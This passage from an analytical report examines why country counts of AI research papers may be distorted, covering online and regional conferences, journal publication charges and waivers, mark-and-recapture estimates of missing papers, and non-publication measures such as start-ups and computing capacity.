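The results from computing conferences are less encouraging. *ICFP 2020 Post-Conference Report* (2021), on a conference about functional programming, gives the location of 971 participants: 48% in North America, 33% in Europe and 16% in Asia. Fifteen were in South America, 12 of them students, and none of the 971 were in Africa. *The EuroSys 2020 Online Conference* (2020) reports a survey of 100 participants in a computer systems conference, 98 of whom were in Europe, Asia or North America. Removing the cost of travel did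 little to increase participation from regions where few people worked on the subject or had heard of the conference.

In ICFP's survey, respondents chose money 205 times, time 159 times and visa difficulties 39 times as reasons for being unable to attend in person. But most participants came from North America and Europe, and a sample of Nigerians might well rank visas much higher.

The evidence on attendance is weaker for AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports a significant increase in participation in 2020 and cites organisers who said the online format drew more researchers from around the world. It also warns that exact attendance is hard to measure. One conference reported the number of users on its online platform, another reported registrations, and a third had to estimate because some people may have joined Zoom anonymously. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at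 major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) still combines online and in-person participants in one series, so a rise does not necessarily mean that more people travelled or took an active part.

*Learning from the Pandemic* (2021) explains that free registration had made the number of registrants a poor guide to participation in a physics conference, so the organisers instead counted the people who stayed connected to Zoom for more than 15 minutes, and found 2,835. AI conferences could publish the same figure by country, perhaps with the number who asked a question or presented.

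A paper count is affected only if authorship also changed. Lower-middle-income countries had 0.8% of ICML papers in both 2017 and 2018, according to figures from Bakhtiarifard and colleagues. Their share at the three main conferences together doubled from 0.6% in 2018 to 1.2% in 2021, then fell to 0.7% in 2024. Online conferences may have raised their share, and the return to travel may have reversed most of that gain.

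There are three reasons to doubt that interpretation. The share was back at 1.1% in 2025, when all three conferences met in person. It had already reached 1.3% at NeurIPS and ICML in 2020, and researchers had submitted their ICML papers that winter, before anyone knew the conference would be online. The World Bank also moved Iran, which has an active AI research community, into the lower-middle group in 2021 and back out in 2024, so part of the rise and fall may reflect Iran's reclassification. The share from low-income countries did not rise.

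Attendance therefore widened much more clearly than authorship. This suggests a lack of research capacity, although newcomers may have needed more than two years to produce a paper.

### Regional and decentralised conferences

Online meetings save money but make it harder to meet people. Participants in *Q-Turn* struggled to socialise online, though most still welcomed the format as more inclusive. *The Future of Software Engineering Conferences* finds that hybrid events still favour in-person attendees and give remote participants fewer chances to engage. It recommends satellite events in several regions, fees adjusted for local purchasing power, and cheaper venues such as universities.

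Simpler venues could save a lot of money. ACL says food and drink alone can cost more than $800 per person, which is more than EACL charges a student for the whole conference. An astronomy meeting described in *One Attempt at Building an Inclusive & Accessible Hybrid Astronomy Conference* (2026) charged in-person participants other than faculty 150 Canadian dollars and online participants 30, and waived the full fee for the roughly 70 people who asked. A small meeting like this can find a cheap venue more easily than a conference with 5,000 participants.

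*The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed plan for changing AI conferences. It would split the conference into three layers. Authors anywhere would submit to a single peer-review system that accepts papers throughout the year. They would present at regional hubs of 50 to 200 people, more than 90% of them from the region, and an online layer would connect the hubs. A paper's acceptance would no longer depend on a distant annual meeting, and a Nigerian student might be able to present in Lagos or Accra for a bus fare.

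ICML's rule on online registration would be enough if only the paper count mattered, so the case for hubs depends on what authors gain from meeting people in person.

The hubs are also the part of the plan most open to objection. If the best-known researchers and the employers gather at the hubs in California and Beijing, participants in Accra will mostly meet one another. They may find good co-authors but miss the people who could hire, fund or cite them. Gokus, Jahnke and colleagues (2024), in *Astronomy's climate emissions*, cite evidence that scientists who fly more are more visible. Visible scientists also get more invitations, though, so they may fly more because they are well known, rather than the reverse. But a student who can't afford the flight to California loses nothing by going to Accra, as long as the hub does not become a reason to stop paying for travel to the larger sites.

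Holding a conference nearby does not guarantee local participants. Africa hosted three of the 258 astronomy conferences in 2019 that Gokus and colleagues analysed. On average, 9% of the participants at those three came from within about 100 kilometres, compared with 21% worldwide. By contrast, one or two New Zealand researchers usually attend a flagship software engineering conference, but 26 attended when a related one met in Auckland in 2025. New Zealand already had the researchers and lacked only a nearby meeting. An African hub would probably work best where a community like the Deep Learning Indaba has already brought people together.

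NeurIPS 2026, which opens at three sites between 6 and 9 December, is a cautious step in this direction. All three sites are in high-income countries, so a researcher from Lagos must still pay for a long flight and apply for a visa. NeurIPS assigns places at oversubscribed sites partly at random, which gives researchers an unusual chance to test the objection about contacts. They could compare authors who got the site they wanted with authors who wanted the same site but did not get it, and count each group's new co-authors and job moves over the next three years. The comparison would have to allow for the weight that NeurIPS gives to need and preference, but it would measure the benefit of a place at the larger site much better than a survey of people who chose where to go.

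## Journal publication charges

Journals publish about twice as many AI papers as conferences do. They don't require authors to travel, but many require an article processing charge (APC), often more than $2,000, after accepting a paper. The charge lowers a country's count only if authors who can't pay it don't publish somewhere else that the database covers.

### Who pays in each type of journal

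Subscription journals charge readers, mostly through university libraries, and usually cost authors nothing. Open-access journals let anyone read for free, and the best-known ones charge an article processing charge (APC), which the author, a grant or a university pays. Many subscription journals are "hybrid", meaning an author can pay an APC to make a single article free to read. A few journals charge neither authors nor readers, because volunteers or public institutions do the work.

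Matthias, Schares and colleagues collected the list prices of 12,540 journals for *Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (2026). In 2025 the median fully open-access journal charged $2,160, but the median article appeared in a journal charging about $2,900, because expensive journals publish more articles. Actual payments are often lower than list prices because publishers give discounts.

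*Assessing the effect of article processing charges on the geographic diversity* (Smith, Merz and colleagues, 2021) gives prices from around 2020 for one AI journal, Elsevier's *Expert Systems With Applications*. The table combines these with the 2025 medians for three publishers.

| Way to publish | Example | Charge to authors |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | *Expert Systems With Applications*, ordinary article | Nothing |
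| Hybrid, open-access option | *Expert Systems With Applications* | $2,640 (2020) |
| Open access with an APC | *Expert Systems With Applications: X* | $2,200 (2020) |
| | IEEE's open-access journals | $2,080 (median, 2025) |
| | Springer Nature's open-access journals | $2,490 (median, 2025) |
| | PLOS, publisher of the very large *PLOS ONE* | $3,040 (median, 2025) |
| Free to authors and readers | JMLR and TMLR | Nothing |

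In December 2020 a Brazilian government stipend for doctoral students was worth $431 a month, so the open-access option at *Expert Systems With Applications* cost six months' income. But the journal and its open-access twin published 1,116 articles over the period that Smith and colleagues studied, and 1,084 of them (97%) were published through the subscription route, which is free for authors. Those articles are harder to read without library access, but they count towards Brazil's or India's research output just as open-access articles do.

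The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) come from the same non-profit organisation. JMLR began in 2000, and volunteers still run it. At the time, the field's main journal, *Machine Learning*, cost institutions about $1,000 a year. In 2001 about two thirds of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board resigned in support of JMLR, arguing that journals should provide access "at a cost that excludes no one".

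*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes the shorter papers that researchers usually send to conferences. Its editors promise on the journal's web page to put technical correctness above subjective significance, which may help authors whose work applies known methods to a local problem. But TMLR published only 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 in 2023, according to *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). The 2024 total is about a tenth of the number at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and under 1% of AI journal papers.

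Most open-access journals charge authors nothing, as Smith and colleagues point out, although the minority that charge publish the vast majority of open-access articles. Many of the free journals are small, and databases may not cover them. A country's paper count therefore depends more on where authors publish after turning down a charge than on the charge itself. Suppose that 30% of a country's papers would go to journals that charge, and that half of those authors can't pay. If four in five of them find another journal in the database, the country loses 3% of its count (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2). If all of them publish in journals outside the database, it loses 15%. These shares are invented, but they show why a study of charges has to track where authors publish instead.

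### ACM's move to open access

ACM, the computing society whose conferences include KDD and WSDM, made all its publications open access on 1 January 2026. Authors at its conferences no longer have the option of publishing for free with access limited to subscribers.

Most authors still pay nothing themselves. Under a scheme called ACM Open, universities can pay a yearly fee that covers all their authors' papers. SIGAPP (2026), ACM's group on applied computing, reports that about 3,000 institutions have joined, covering around 76% of papers at ACM conferences. The Web Conference's earlier notice, *ACM APC Policy*, gave figures of 2,700 institutions and 75%. Adding about 300 members raised the share by only one percentage point, which suggests that the universities still outside the scheme each publish few ACM papers.

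For authors at those universities, ACM's *Policy on Geographic APC Waivers and Discounts* sets the 2026 charge for a conference paper at $250 if any author is an ACM member and $350 otherwise. These rates are temporarily reduced from list prices of $700 and $1,000. Journal articles cost $950 or $1,450. ACM had planned to charge the full price in 2027 but has since approved another subsidy, with conference rates of $500 and $750.

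| Corresponding author's country | Reduction | Conference paper, 2026 | Conference paper, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Uganda, Burundi | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| India | 50% | $125 or $175 | $250 or $375 |
| Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Indonesia | None | $250 or $350 | $500 or $750 |

(The 2027 column assumes that ACM keeps the same reductions and applies them to the new rates.)

The full waivers come from two agreements, one with Research4Life, a partnership of United Nations agencies and publishers, and one with EIFL, a non-profit organisation that negotiates for libraries. EIFL's *ACM Free Open Access Publishing* lists 25 countries and territories. Lower-middle-income countries outside both agreements get the 50% discount.

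Authors in an upper-middle-income country that has no negotiated agreement have to pay ACM's article processing charge (APC) if their university has not joined ACM Open. Brazil, Mexico and South Africa are not on ACM's *List of Countries Qualifying for APC Waivers*. Armenia and Georgia are also upper-middle-income countries, but their authors pay nothing because EIFL negotiated for them.

Authors without a geographic waiver can request a waiver for financial hardship, but ACM warns that these are rare. SIGDOC, another ACM group, expected "a very small number" of them in *ACM Transition to Open Access* (2025). The charge is in addition to conference registration.

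ACM would prefer that authors persuade their university to join ACM Open, but this can be a bad deal for a small department. According to Computing in the Liberal Arts' *ACM Open Discussion*, which faculty at small colleges prepared, an institution with up to three papers a year pays $6,000, or its previous spending on reading access if that was lower. Three conference papers by non-members would cost $1,050 in 2026 and $2,250 in 2027. A university that never subscribed to ACM's library might join cheaply, but one with a substantial subscription would save money by staying out and leaving its authors to pay.

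### How a waiver works

At most publishers, an author's chance of a waiver depends on four steps.

1. The publisher takes the country of the corresponding author, who handles the submission, from that author's institution.
2. It looks the country up in the World Bank's income groups or on a list such as Research4Life's.
3. It may check where the co-authors work.
4. It applies the reduction automatically, or waits for the author to ask.

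Publishers have different discount rules for lower-middle-income countries. Springer Nature's *APC waivers and discounts* gives full waivers to low-income countries and a 50% discount to lower-middle-income countries with a gross domestic product (GDP) under $200 billion in 2025. India's GDP is many times that, so Indian authors get no discount under this rule. IEEE's *2026 Geographical (GEO) Discount* gives most lower-middle-income countries a 50% discount, but gives India, Egypt, Pakistan, the Philippines and Vietnam only 25%.

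| Country | ACM | IEEE | Springer Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi (low income) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kenya (lower-middle) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| India (lower-middle) | 50% | 25% | None |
| Brazil, South Africa (upper-middle) | None | None | None |

At IEEE's median price of $2,080, a Kenyan author would pay $1,040, an Indian $1,560 and a Brazilian the full amount. Publishers presumably exclude large middle-income countries from discounts because they publish so much that the discounts would be expensive. But total GDP is a poor measure of what a lecturer can afford, since India's is large mainly because it has over a billion people.

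Authors can also lose a discount when their country moves to a higher income group. Springer Nature uses the July 2026 income groups, so its half-price rule no longer covers authors in Jordan. Their salaries didn't rise when revised statistics moved the country up a group.

The third step matters for international teams. Around 2020, Elsevier waived a charge only if every co-author worked in an eligible country. *Evolution of article processing charges in medicine* (2026) finds that a co-author from a high-income country still tends to cancel the waiver, and warns that this may discourage collaboration. The rule is reasonable if a Ugandan team's German co-author has a grant, but less so if that co-author is a student without one. ACM considers only the corresponding author's country, so the same team could publish there for free by giving a Ugandan member that role. If many teams do this,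 it will distort any count that credits papers to the corresponding author's country.

An automatic waiver is much more useful than one on request. ACM recognises authors from the EIFL countries when they submit. In astronomy, authors must often request a waiver at submission and learn the answer only after acceptance, according to *Picture an Astronomer* (2025). Those who don't qualify by country may have to explain their lack of money and get a declaration from their institution, which some find humiliating. A careful author who can't risk a $2,000 bill will choose another journal, and that choice won't appear in waiver records.

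Some publishers have begun to help middle-income countries. In March 2026 the physics publisher IOP Publishing introduced a 30% discount for eligible upper-middle-income countries, its first for that group (Library Learning Space, 2026). Elsevier announced country-based prices for 142 open-access journals, starting in January 2024 (*Elsevier introduces geographical pricing pilot to support authors*, 2023), and Springer Nature is testing a similar scheme.

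Authors without a waiver don't necessarily pay, either. Matthias and colleagues cite research that places South Africa alongside Europe as a leader in hybrid open access, which has grown mostly through agreements between libraries and publishers. A South African author whose university has such an agreement may pay nothing to publish in a journal that offers South Africa no discount.

### What studies of charges and authors have found

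The most useful comparison uses Elsevier's "mirror" journals. From 2018, Elsevier gave some hybrid journals an open-access mirror with the same editors, reviewing and standards, so the main difference for authors was the compulsory publication charge. Smith and colleagues recorded where the first author of each article worked, for 975 articles in 38 mirror journals and 36,232 in their parent hybrid journals.

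Authors in high-income countries wrote 81% of the mirror articles and 47.5% of the subscription articles in the parent journals. One of the paper's tables gives a narrower gap, 78% against 57%, for co-authored articles. Authors in poorer countries wrote a much larger share of the subscription articles, which were free to publish, than of the mirror articles, as one would expect if the charge put them off.

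The researchers also measured geographic diversity with the index

*D* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

where each *p* is one country's share of the articles. Two countries with half each give *D* = 2, but if one has 90%, *D* falls to 1.2. To compare groups of equal size, they drew 1,000 random samples of subscription articles that matched the mirrors journal by journal. Without China and the United States, co-authored mirror articles scored 19.9 and the subscription samples averaged 24.7. With all countries included, the order reversed, to 15.6 and 9.3, because authors in China wrote so many of the subscription articles. The finding that charges reduce diversity therefore depends on leaving out the two largest producers. There is a case for doing so, since one dominant country can hide differences among all the others, but the income shares are easier to interpret.

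Smith and colleagues stress that none of the 975 mirror articles had a first author in a low-income country. This is weak evidence that charges deterred such authors, because they wrote just 41 of the roughly 34,400 subscription articles, and at that rate about one mirror article would be expected. They also wrote 13 open-access articles in the parent journals, or 0.7% of the open-access articles there, compared with 0.1% of the subscription articles. Funders or foreign co-authors may have paid the charges for these. The numbers are tiny, but they don't suggest that charges affect the poorest countries most.

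A larger study, *Which Factors are associated with Open Access Publishing?* (Momeni, Dietze and colleagues, 2022), supports this. It covered 522,411 Springer Nature articles from 2017 and 2018. Authors in low-income countries, who could get full waivers, had the highest share of articles in open-access journals. Those in lower-middle-income countries, who could get only discounts, had the lowest. Momeni and colleagues infer that the discount was too small to persuade them to publish in those journals.

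That inference is weakly supported. The correlation between eligibility for a discount and open-access publishing was only −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. When the researchers adjusted for journal rank, field, national income and several other factors, the association reversed, and authors eligible for a discount had 1.7 times the odds of publishing open access. The result for full waivers held after the same adjustment.

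Ukraine's case is closer to an experiment. After Russia's invasion in 2022, five large publishers waived all charges for Ukrainian corresponding authors in their fully open-access journals. In *APC waivers and Ukraine's publishing output in Gold OA journals*, Nazarovets (2025) counted papers with a Ukrainian affiliation in those journals.

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
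| Papers | 380 | 346 | 344 | 376 | 572 | 643 |

The number rose by 71% between 2022 and 2024, during a war. A delay of about a year is plausible, given how long journals take to review papers. Nazarovets doesn't claim that the waivers caused the whole increase, because foreign grants and partnerships also increased and only the publishers know which papers had a waiver.

The study's omission of every other publisher matters even more for a country count. If Ukrainian researchers moved papers to Elsevier from MDPI, a large open-access publisher that offered no such waiver, Ukraine's total stayed the same. Counting Ukraine's papers at all publishers over the same years would show whether the waivers led to additional publications or only moved papers to better journals.

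One beneficiary's account favours the second possibility. Kabir Bindawa Abdullahi, a researcher at a Nigerian university, paid 20% of the normal charge under Elsevier's country-based prices. Abdullahi told the publisher in *How can we make open access more equitable* that the alternative without the discount would have been a journal with a very low charge.

Little is known about what LMICs spend on publication charges. Matthias and colleagues estimate that the world paid 14 publishers $3.7 billion in 2025, four times the 2019 amount after adjusting for inflation, but they multiply list prices by numbers of articles and don't break the total down by country. The best records of actual payments come from universities and funders in Europe and North America. For Ukraine, *APCs and citation impact of Gold OA articles authored by Ukrainian scholars* (2025) estimates that the median list price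 for one group of papers rose from €1,200 in 2020–2021 to €1,598 in 2022–2023, while waivers cut the median payment to €700. Using list prices for that group would therefore give an estimate more than twice the actual cost.

The same study found that higher charges came with only small gains in citations. Authors who avoid expensive journals may therefore lose little in a ranking by citations, at least in Ukraine.

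### How far the findings apply to AI

These studies cover science as a whole, and charges probably matter less in AI. Authors can post preprints on arXiv for free, and the Stanford HAI count includes preprints, so a paper whose author can't afford a journal still counts if its record lists an institution. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR charge for registration but have no APC, so journal charges can't explain the low share of Africa or India at the top venues.

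IEEE, a major publisher of AI research, received only about $47 million (1.3%) of the $3.7 billion. Elsevier, Springer Nature and MDPI also publish AI papers, so this is only weak evidence that charges play a smaller part in engineering than in medicine, where funders often require open access.

The researchers most at risk from publication charges work on applied AI in middle-income countries. A Brazilian team that uses neural networks to read chest scans may want to publish in a medical journal that is open-access only, and may work in a field where few people post preprints. A team in Burundi would probably get a full waiver from the same publisher. Charges are therefore a better explanation for some missing papers from Brazil than for the very low counts of the poorest countries.

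ACM's new terms allow a direct test of this. Some Brazilian universities will belong to ACM Open, and the charge for the rest doubles in 2027. If KDD submissions from non-members fall between 2025 and 2027 while those from members hold steady, the charge is the likely cause. Looking up the same authors in OpenAlex a year later would show whether they published elsewhere.

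## Estimating the error and reporting a corrected comparison

An analyst can estimate how many published papers a country count misses and show how much the result depends on the method. Losses before publication are harder to measure because databases have no record of unpublished papers.

### A procedure for the comparison

1. State the question in one sentence. "Where do people with AI research skills work?" calls for a count of authors at all venues, while "Which countries shape new methods?" calls for papers at leading conferences.
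2. Calculate the result under several defensible choices. Two databases, two sets of venues and two ways of sharing credit give eight versions.
3. Report the lowest and highest result for each country, and mark every pair of countries that changes places.
4. Add a local database for each country that has one, and show its papers in a separate column.
5. Estimate how many papers all the databases miss.
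6. List the barriers that the count cannot detect, such as visa refusals, fees and the extra work of writing in English.

Each choice in the second step has to suit the question, because an unsuitable one would widen the range without adding information. The analyst should make all the choices before seeing the results, as with lists of venues.

The choice of venues matters partly because countries reward different kinds of publication. Belay and colleagues report that research evaluation in many African countries favours journals over conferences, especially journals indexed in Scopus or Web of Science. They expect this to discourage submissions to the main language-processing conferences and to cause automated surveys like theirs to miss African work. Any comparison with Africa therefore needs a version that includes journals.

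South Africa has a suitable local database, SA Knowledgebase. *A national study of postdoctoral research fellows in South Africa* (2025) describes it as covering South African academics' articles in every journal that the government recognises for subsidy. These include journals in Web of Science, Scopus and two other international lists, as well as local journals approved by the higher education department. Scopus joined the recognised lists only in 2016, so a rise in the article count that year may reflect the longer list of journals. The database belongs to a research centre, so outsiders can't simply download it.

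An invented example shows why one number is not enough. An international database has 600 AI papers from Country X and 700 from Country Y. X's national database has 300 AI papers from X, 90 of which are also in the international database. Y's national database has 100 from Y, 50 of which are also in the international database.

| Method | Country X | Country Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| International database, full counting | 600 | 700 | Y |
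| International database, fractional counting | 420 | 390 | X |
| Top conferences only | 6 | 14 | Y |
| Both databases, each paper once | 810 | 750 | X |
| Estimated total, including papers in neither | 2,000 | 1,400 | X |

The full table suggests that X publishes more AI research in total and that Y does better at top conferences. A ranking that used only the first row would put Y ahead. Choosing a single winner requires deciding whether total output or performance at top conferences matters more.

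### Papers that two databases both miss

The last row of the table uses mark-and-recapture, a method from biology. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second group. If 30% of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of the population. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015) applies this method to literature searches.

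Each database works like one catch. The international database has 90 of the 300 papers in X's national database, or 30%. If those 300 are typical of all X's AI papers, the international database has 30% of the total, which is therefore 600 / 0.3 = 2,000. With *N*ₐ papers in one database, *N*ᵦ in the other and *N*ₐᵦ in both, the formula is

*N* = *N*ₐ × *N*ᵦ / *N*ₐᵦ

The two databases together have 810 papers (600 + 300 − 90), so about 1,190 are in neither.

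The estimate of 2,000 would be uncertain even if the method's assumptions held. With 300 papers to check, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 1,700 to 2,400. The uncertainty is greater for small countries. If the databases have 14 and 7 papers and share 2, the estimate is 49, but one more match would make it 33 and one fewer would make it 98. Combining several years of papers reduces this uncertainty.

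*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for the method. Applied to papers, they are:

- A paper's presence in one database doesn't change its chance of being in the other (independence).
- The analyst correctly recognises papers that are in both.
- Every paper has the same chance of getting into a given database.
- The set of papers stays the same, so both downloads should cover the same publication years and take place at about the same time.

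Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Scopus and Web of Science both select for established journals, so a paper in one is more likely than average to be in the other. This makes *N*ₐᵦ too large, and because the formula divides by *N*ₐᵦ, the estimate is too low.

Figures from Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck's study of African journals show how large this error can be. They matched papers across databases by DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register. OpenAlex had about 293,000 of the papers in Scopus and 271,000 of those in Web of Science. Their totals imply that about 258,000 papers were in all three. Applying the formula to these Scopus and Web of Science papers gives an estimated total of 308,000, and the two databases together had 306,000. An analyst with only these two databases would conclude that almost nothing was missing. But OpenAlex had 891,000 papers from African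 journals. Some of the additional 585,000 may be editorials or notices, but surely not all of them.

Conversely, the estimate is too high when a national database concentrates on journals that the international ones leave out, because the overlap is then too small. If X's two databases shared only 9 papers, the formula would give 20,000.

Two databases aren't enough to tell which of these errors is present. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which applies the method to deaths at work in Norway, cites a warning that nobody can directly test independence or equal chances of inclusion. For AI research, the publication lists of a few university departments could be the third source.

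SA Knowledgebase would be a bad database to pair with Scopus because it includes South African academics' Scopus papers by design. All of those papers would be in both databases, so the formula would give an estimate of zero papers missing from SA Knowledgebase.

Unequal chances of inclusion also lower the estimate. Suppose X has 1,000 papers in international journals and 1,000 in local ones. Database A includes 50% of the international papers and 10% of the local ones, and database B includes 25% and 5%. The databases again have 600 and 300 papers, but they share 130 even if they are independent within each group. The formula gives 1,385 papers instead of the true 2,000. Estimating each group separately gives the correct total, because 500 × 250 / 125 and 100 × 50 / 5 both equal 1,000. An analyst should therefore separate at least local journals, international journals and conferences.

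Matching papers only by DOI can hide most of the missing research. OpenAlex has 98% of the papers with a DOI on African Journals Online, but 54% of the papers on the site have no DOI. If OpenAlex had none of those, its coverage of the site would be only 45%, and the estimated number of papers in African journals would be 2.3 million, compared with the 1.06 million in OpenAlex. Searching OpenAlex for the titles of a few hundred papers without DOIs would narrow the range of possible coverage.

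Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, estimated the number of English scholarly documents on the web from the overlap between Google Scholar and Microsoft's academic search engine, which OpenAlex later drew on. They collected the papers that cited 150 chosen works in each engine and matched them by title, counting two titles as a match if their two-word sequences were similar enough. They checked matches by hand and found mistakes in fewer than 2%. Microsoft's engine had 41.8% of the citing papers that Google Scholar had. It listed about 47.8 million English documents, and dividing that by 41.8% gives a total of about 114 million. Khabsa and Giles call this a lower bound, because a document in one engine is more likely to be in the other. For computer science they estimated 6.9 to 8.2 million documents, about twice the number in Microsoft's engine.

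The analyst must also define AI the same way in both databases. *A comparison of different methods of identifying publications* (2022) tested four methods of finding research on climate action. Any two shared only 13% to 29% of their papers, partly because their search strategies differed. If different definitions of AI halved X's overlap from 90 to 45, the estimate would double to 4,000 even though the databases still held the same papers.

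### How much undercounting could explain

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 1.3 billion people, nearly 16% of the world's population, and 0.83% of the AI publications in the Stanford count. Leaving out papers with no known region raises its share to 1.32%. If *S* is the region's current share and *P* is the share it would need, its recorded papers would have to grow by a factor of

*k* = [*P* / (1 − *P*)] / [*S* / (1 − *S*)]

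while other regions' counts stayed the same. For a round 15% of the world's papers, *k* is 13, and for 16% it is 14. Matching North America's number of papers per person would take a factor of more than 30. Poor regions usually do less research per person, so a share equal to population is a demanding target. It is useful here only for testing whether undercounting could explain the whole gap.

The next table adds the errors from earlier sections one at a time, with deliberately pessimistic values for Africa. The value for missing institutions comes from Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck, who found that 63% of the 585,000 African-journal papers that were in OpenAlex but in neither selective database had no recorded institution. This is a better figure than the one from the small hand-checked sample.

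| Correction, added to those above it | Sub-Saharan Africa's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83% |
| Leave out papers with no known region | 1.32% |
| Assume instead that 63% of the region's papers lost their country | 2.2% |
| Assume that OpenAlex misses 55% of the region's papers | 4.8% |
| Assume that software finds 60% of its AI papers and 87% of everyone else's | 6.8% |

Even with all these corrections, the region has less than half the share that its population would suggest. The last two rows also assume that OpenAlex has every paper from the rest of the world, which it doesn't. Replacing the 63% loss of institutions with the 80% found in the hand-checked sample would give a final share of about 12%, still below the target. Many African AI papers appear in international journals with much better records, so the true share is probably closer to 2% than to 7%.

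The test is less decisive for larger groups. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), LMICs other than China and India have 48% of the world's population and 23% of its AI papers. They would need about three times their recorded papers for their share of papers to match their share of population. Searches of Scopus and China's CNKI suggested an undercount of roughly that size for Chinese research.

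The 23% may be too high, however. In a chapter of the World Bank report, all LMICs together account for 46% of AI publications from 2000 to 2024. China accounts for 70% of the upper-middle-income group's papers, and India for 68% of the lower-middle-income group's. That would leave about 14% of the world's papers for all the other LMICs, and the required factor would be nearly six.

Those countries produce 15% of the world's GDP, and their share of papers is close to or above that. This fits the explanation that they do less research because they have less money, but doesn't prove it.

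### Measures that do not rely on papers

Errors in publication databases can't directly affect a count of companies or data centres. The table uses the World Bank's figures for the world's AI models, start-ups, investment and computing facilities.

| Measure | High-income countries | LMICs without China and India | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 17% | 48% | None for this purpose |
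| AI papers | 54% | 23%, or perhaps 14% | Missing papers and affiliations |
| Notable AI models | 87% | Under 1% | Researchers choose the models by hand |
| AI start-ups | 86% | 4% | Few data on poorer countries |
| Venture capital for AI start-ups | 91% | Under 1% | Measures private money, not research |
| Capacity of data centres that rent out space | 77% | No separate figure (all LMICs have 23%) | Omits companies' private data centres |

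Poorer countries do better on papers than on any other AI measure. If missing papers were the main reason for the gap between richer and poorer countries, measures that don't count papers should show a smaller gap, but they show a larger one.

The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them share weaknesses. The start-up and funding figures both depend on finding companies. A Kenyan company that serves local customers and has never raised foreign money may be missing from the list of start-ups, and it adds nothing to the investment total either. Part of the agreement may come from both figures missing the same companies, as can happen with two similar databases.

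The list of notable models also depends partly on publications. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census and explains that the research group Epoch AI selects models for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates. A useful model for translating Hausa could meet none of these criteria.

The World Bank's 87% figure covers models since the 1950s and counts only the lead contributor's country. China has 13% of those models, India has two models and Argentina has one. For 2025, Stanford HAI credits China with 30 of 95 models, though it counts a model for every country with an author on it. The historical figure therefore understates China's current position, but it probably describes most other LMICs well enough.

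The start-up data come from a commercial list of about 21,000 companies. The World Bank report puts India's share at 4%, which would be about 840 companies, but gives the number as 27. The 27 is probably a misprint and shouldn't be copied into a country comparison.

Projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are less concentrated. According to Stanford HAI, the United States' share of AI projects with at least ten stars, a sign of interest from other users, fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 31.7% in 2025. India had 5.2% and China 11%, though China's figure is too low because the data omit Chinese platforms.

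The threshold of ten stars removes over 96% of the 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub. Many of the removed projects are personal experiments, but some may be tools with a small local audience. Stanford HAI also groups 27.6% of the projects under "rest of the world", which includes both Japan and Kenya, so the published figures can't measure the position of most LMICs.

### Computing power and the capacity gap

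Data centres are better evidence of research capacity than venture capital is, because researchers need computers to run experiments. Upper-middle-income countries have 18% of the rented data-centre capacity in the World Bank's figures, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%.

Researchers can also rent computing power from abroad, so a country without data centres could still do a lot of AI research, but the poorest countries rent very little. In 2023 the United States supplied 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. About 84% went to high-income countries, most of the rest to middle-income countries, and almost none to low-income ones. These figures cover business computing as well as research, so they are only a rough guide to researchers' access.

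*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) reports that the specialised chips needed to train large models are scarce in Africa outside a few technology centres, and that daily power cuts affect much of West and Central Africa. African researchers have often had to use data centres in Europe or the United States, which adds delays and transfer costs. One gigabyte of mobile data costs about 5% of average monthly income, more than twice the 2% target set by a United Nations commission.

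Agbeyangi and Lukose say Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centres, and they use the same figure for its share of data centre capacity. The figure fits their other numbers only as a share of capacity. They count about 256 data centres in Africa, while Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States. If the United States has almost half the world's data centres, as Okolo and Raji report, Africa has about 2%. Its share of capacity could still be under 1% because many African centres are small.

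A lack of trained people also limits research, and sending more computers to universities would not fix it. The World Bank estimates that fewer than 10% of people in high-income countries have advanced digital skills, compared with 3.5% in upper-middle-income, 1.6% in lower-middle-income and under 1% in low-income countries. In Nigeria and Bangladesh, three to four times as many skilled people leave as arrive. Okolo and Raji trace part of the shortage to schools, citing an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by age ten.

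Computing power seems to matter more for papers at top venues than for the total number of papers. India alone has 12.4% of AI publications with a known country, while all lower-middle-income countries, including India, have 5% of data-centre capacity and only about 1% of the papers at the three main machine learning conferences. A researcher can write a useful paper with a laptop and a small dataset, but developing a new method for training large models usually takes more equipment. A count of all papers therefore probably understates the capacity gap for research on the largest models.

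### Errors that make a country's count too high

Corrections that only add papers will favour countries whose counts are already inflated. If a database has *N* papers from a country, a fraction *f* of them are not genuine research and the database covers a fraction *c* of the genuine ones, the corrected number is

*N* × (1 − *f*) / *c*

If a database records 1,000 papers from a country, 20% of them worthless, and covers 80% of the country's genuine papers, then the 800 genuine papers it records imply a true total of 1,000. The two errors cancel out. An analyst who corrected only for coverage would report 1,250.

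Publication bonuses are one source of inflation in article counts. South Africa's subsidy gives universities a reason to encourage more articles, but also to record every eligible one, which makes the national database more complete. Cash bonuses for individual authors create a stronger temptation to inflate output, especially where the bonus is large compared with a salary.

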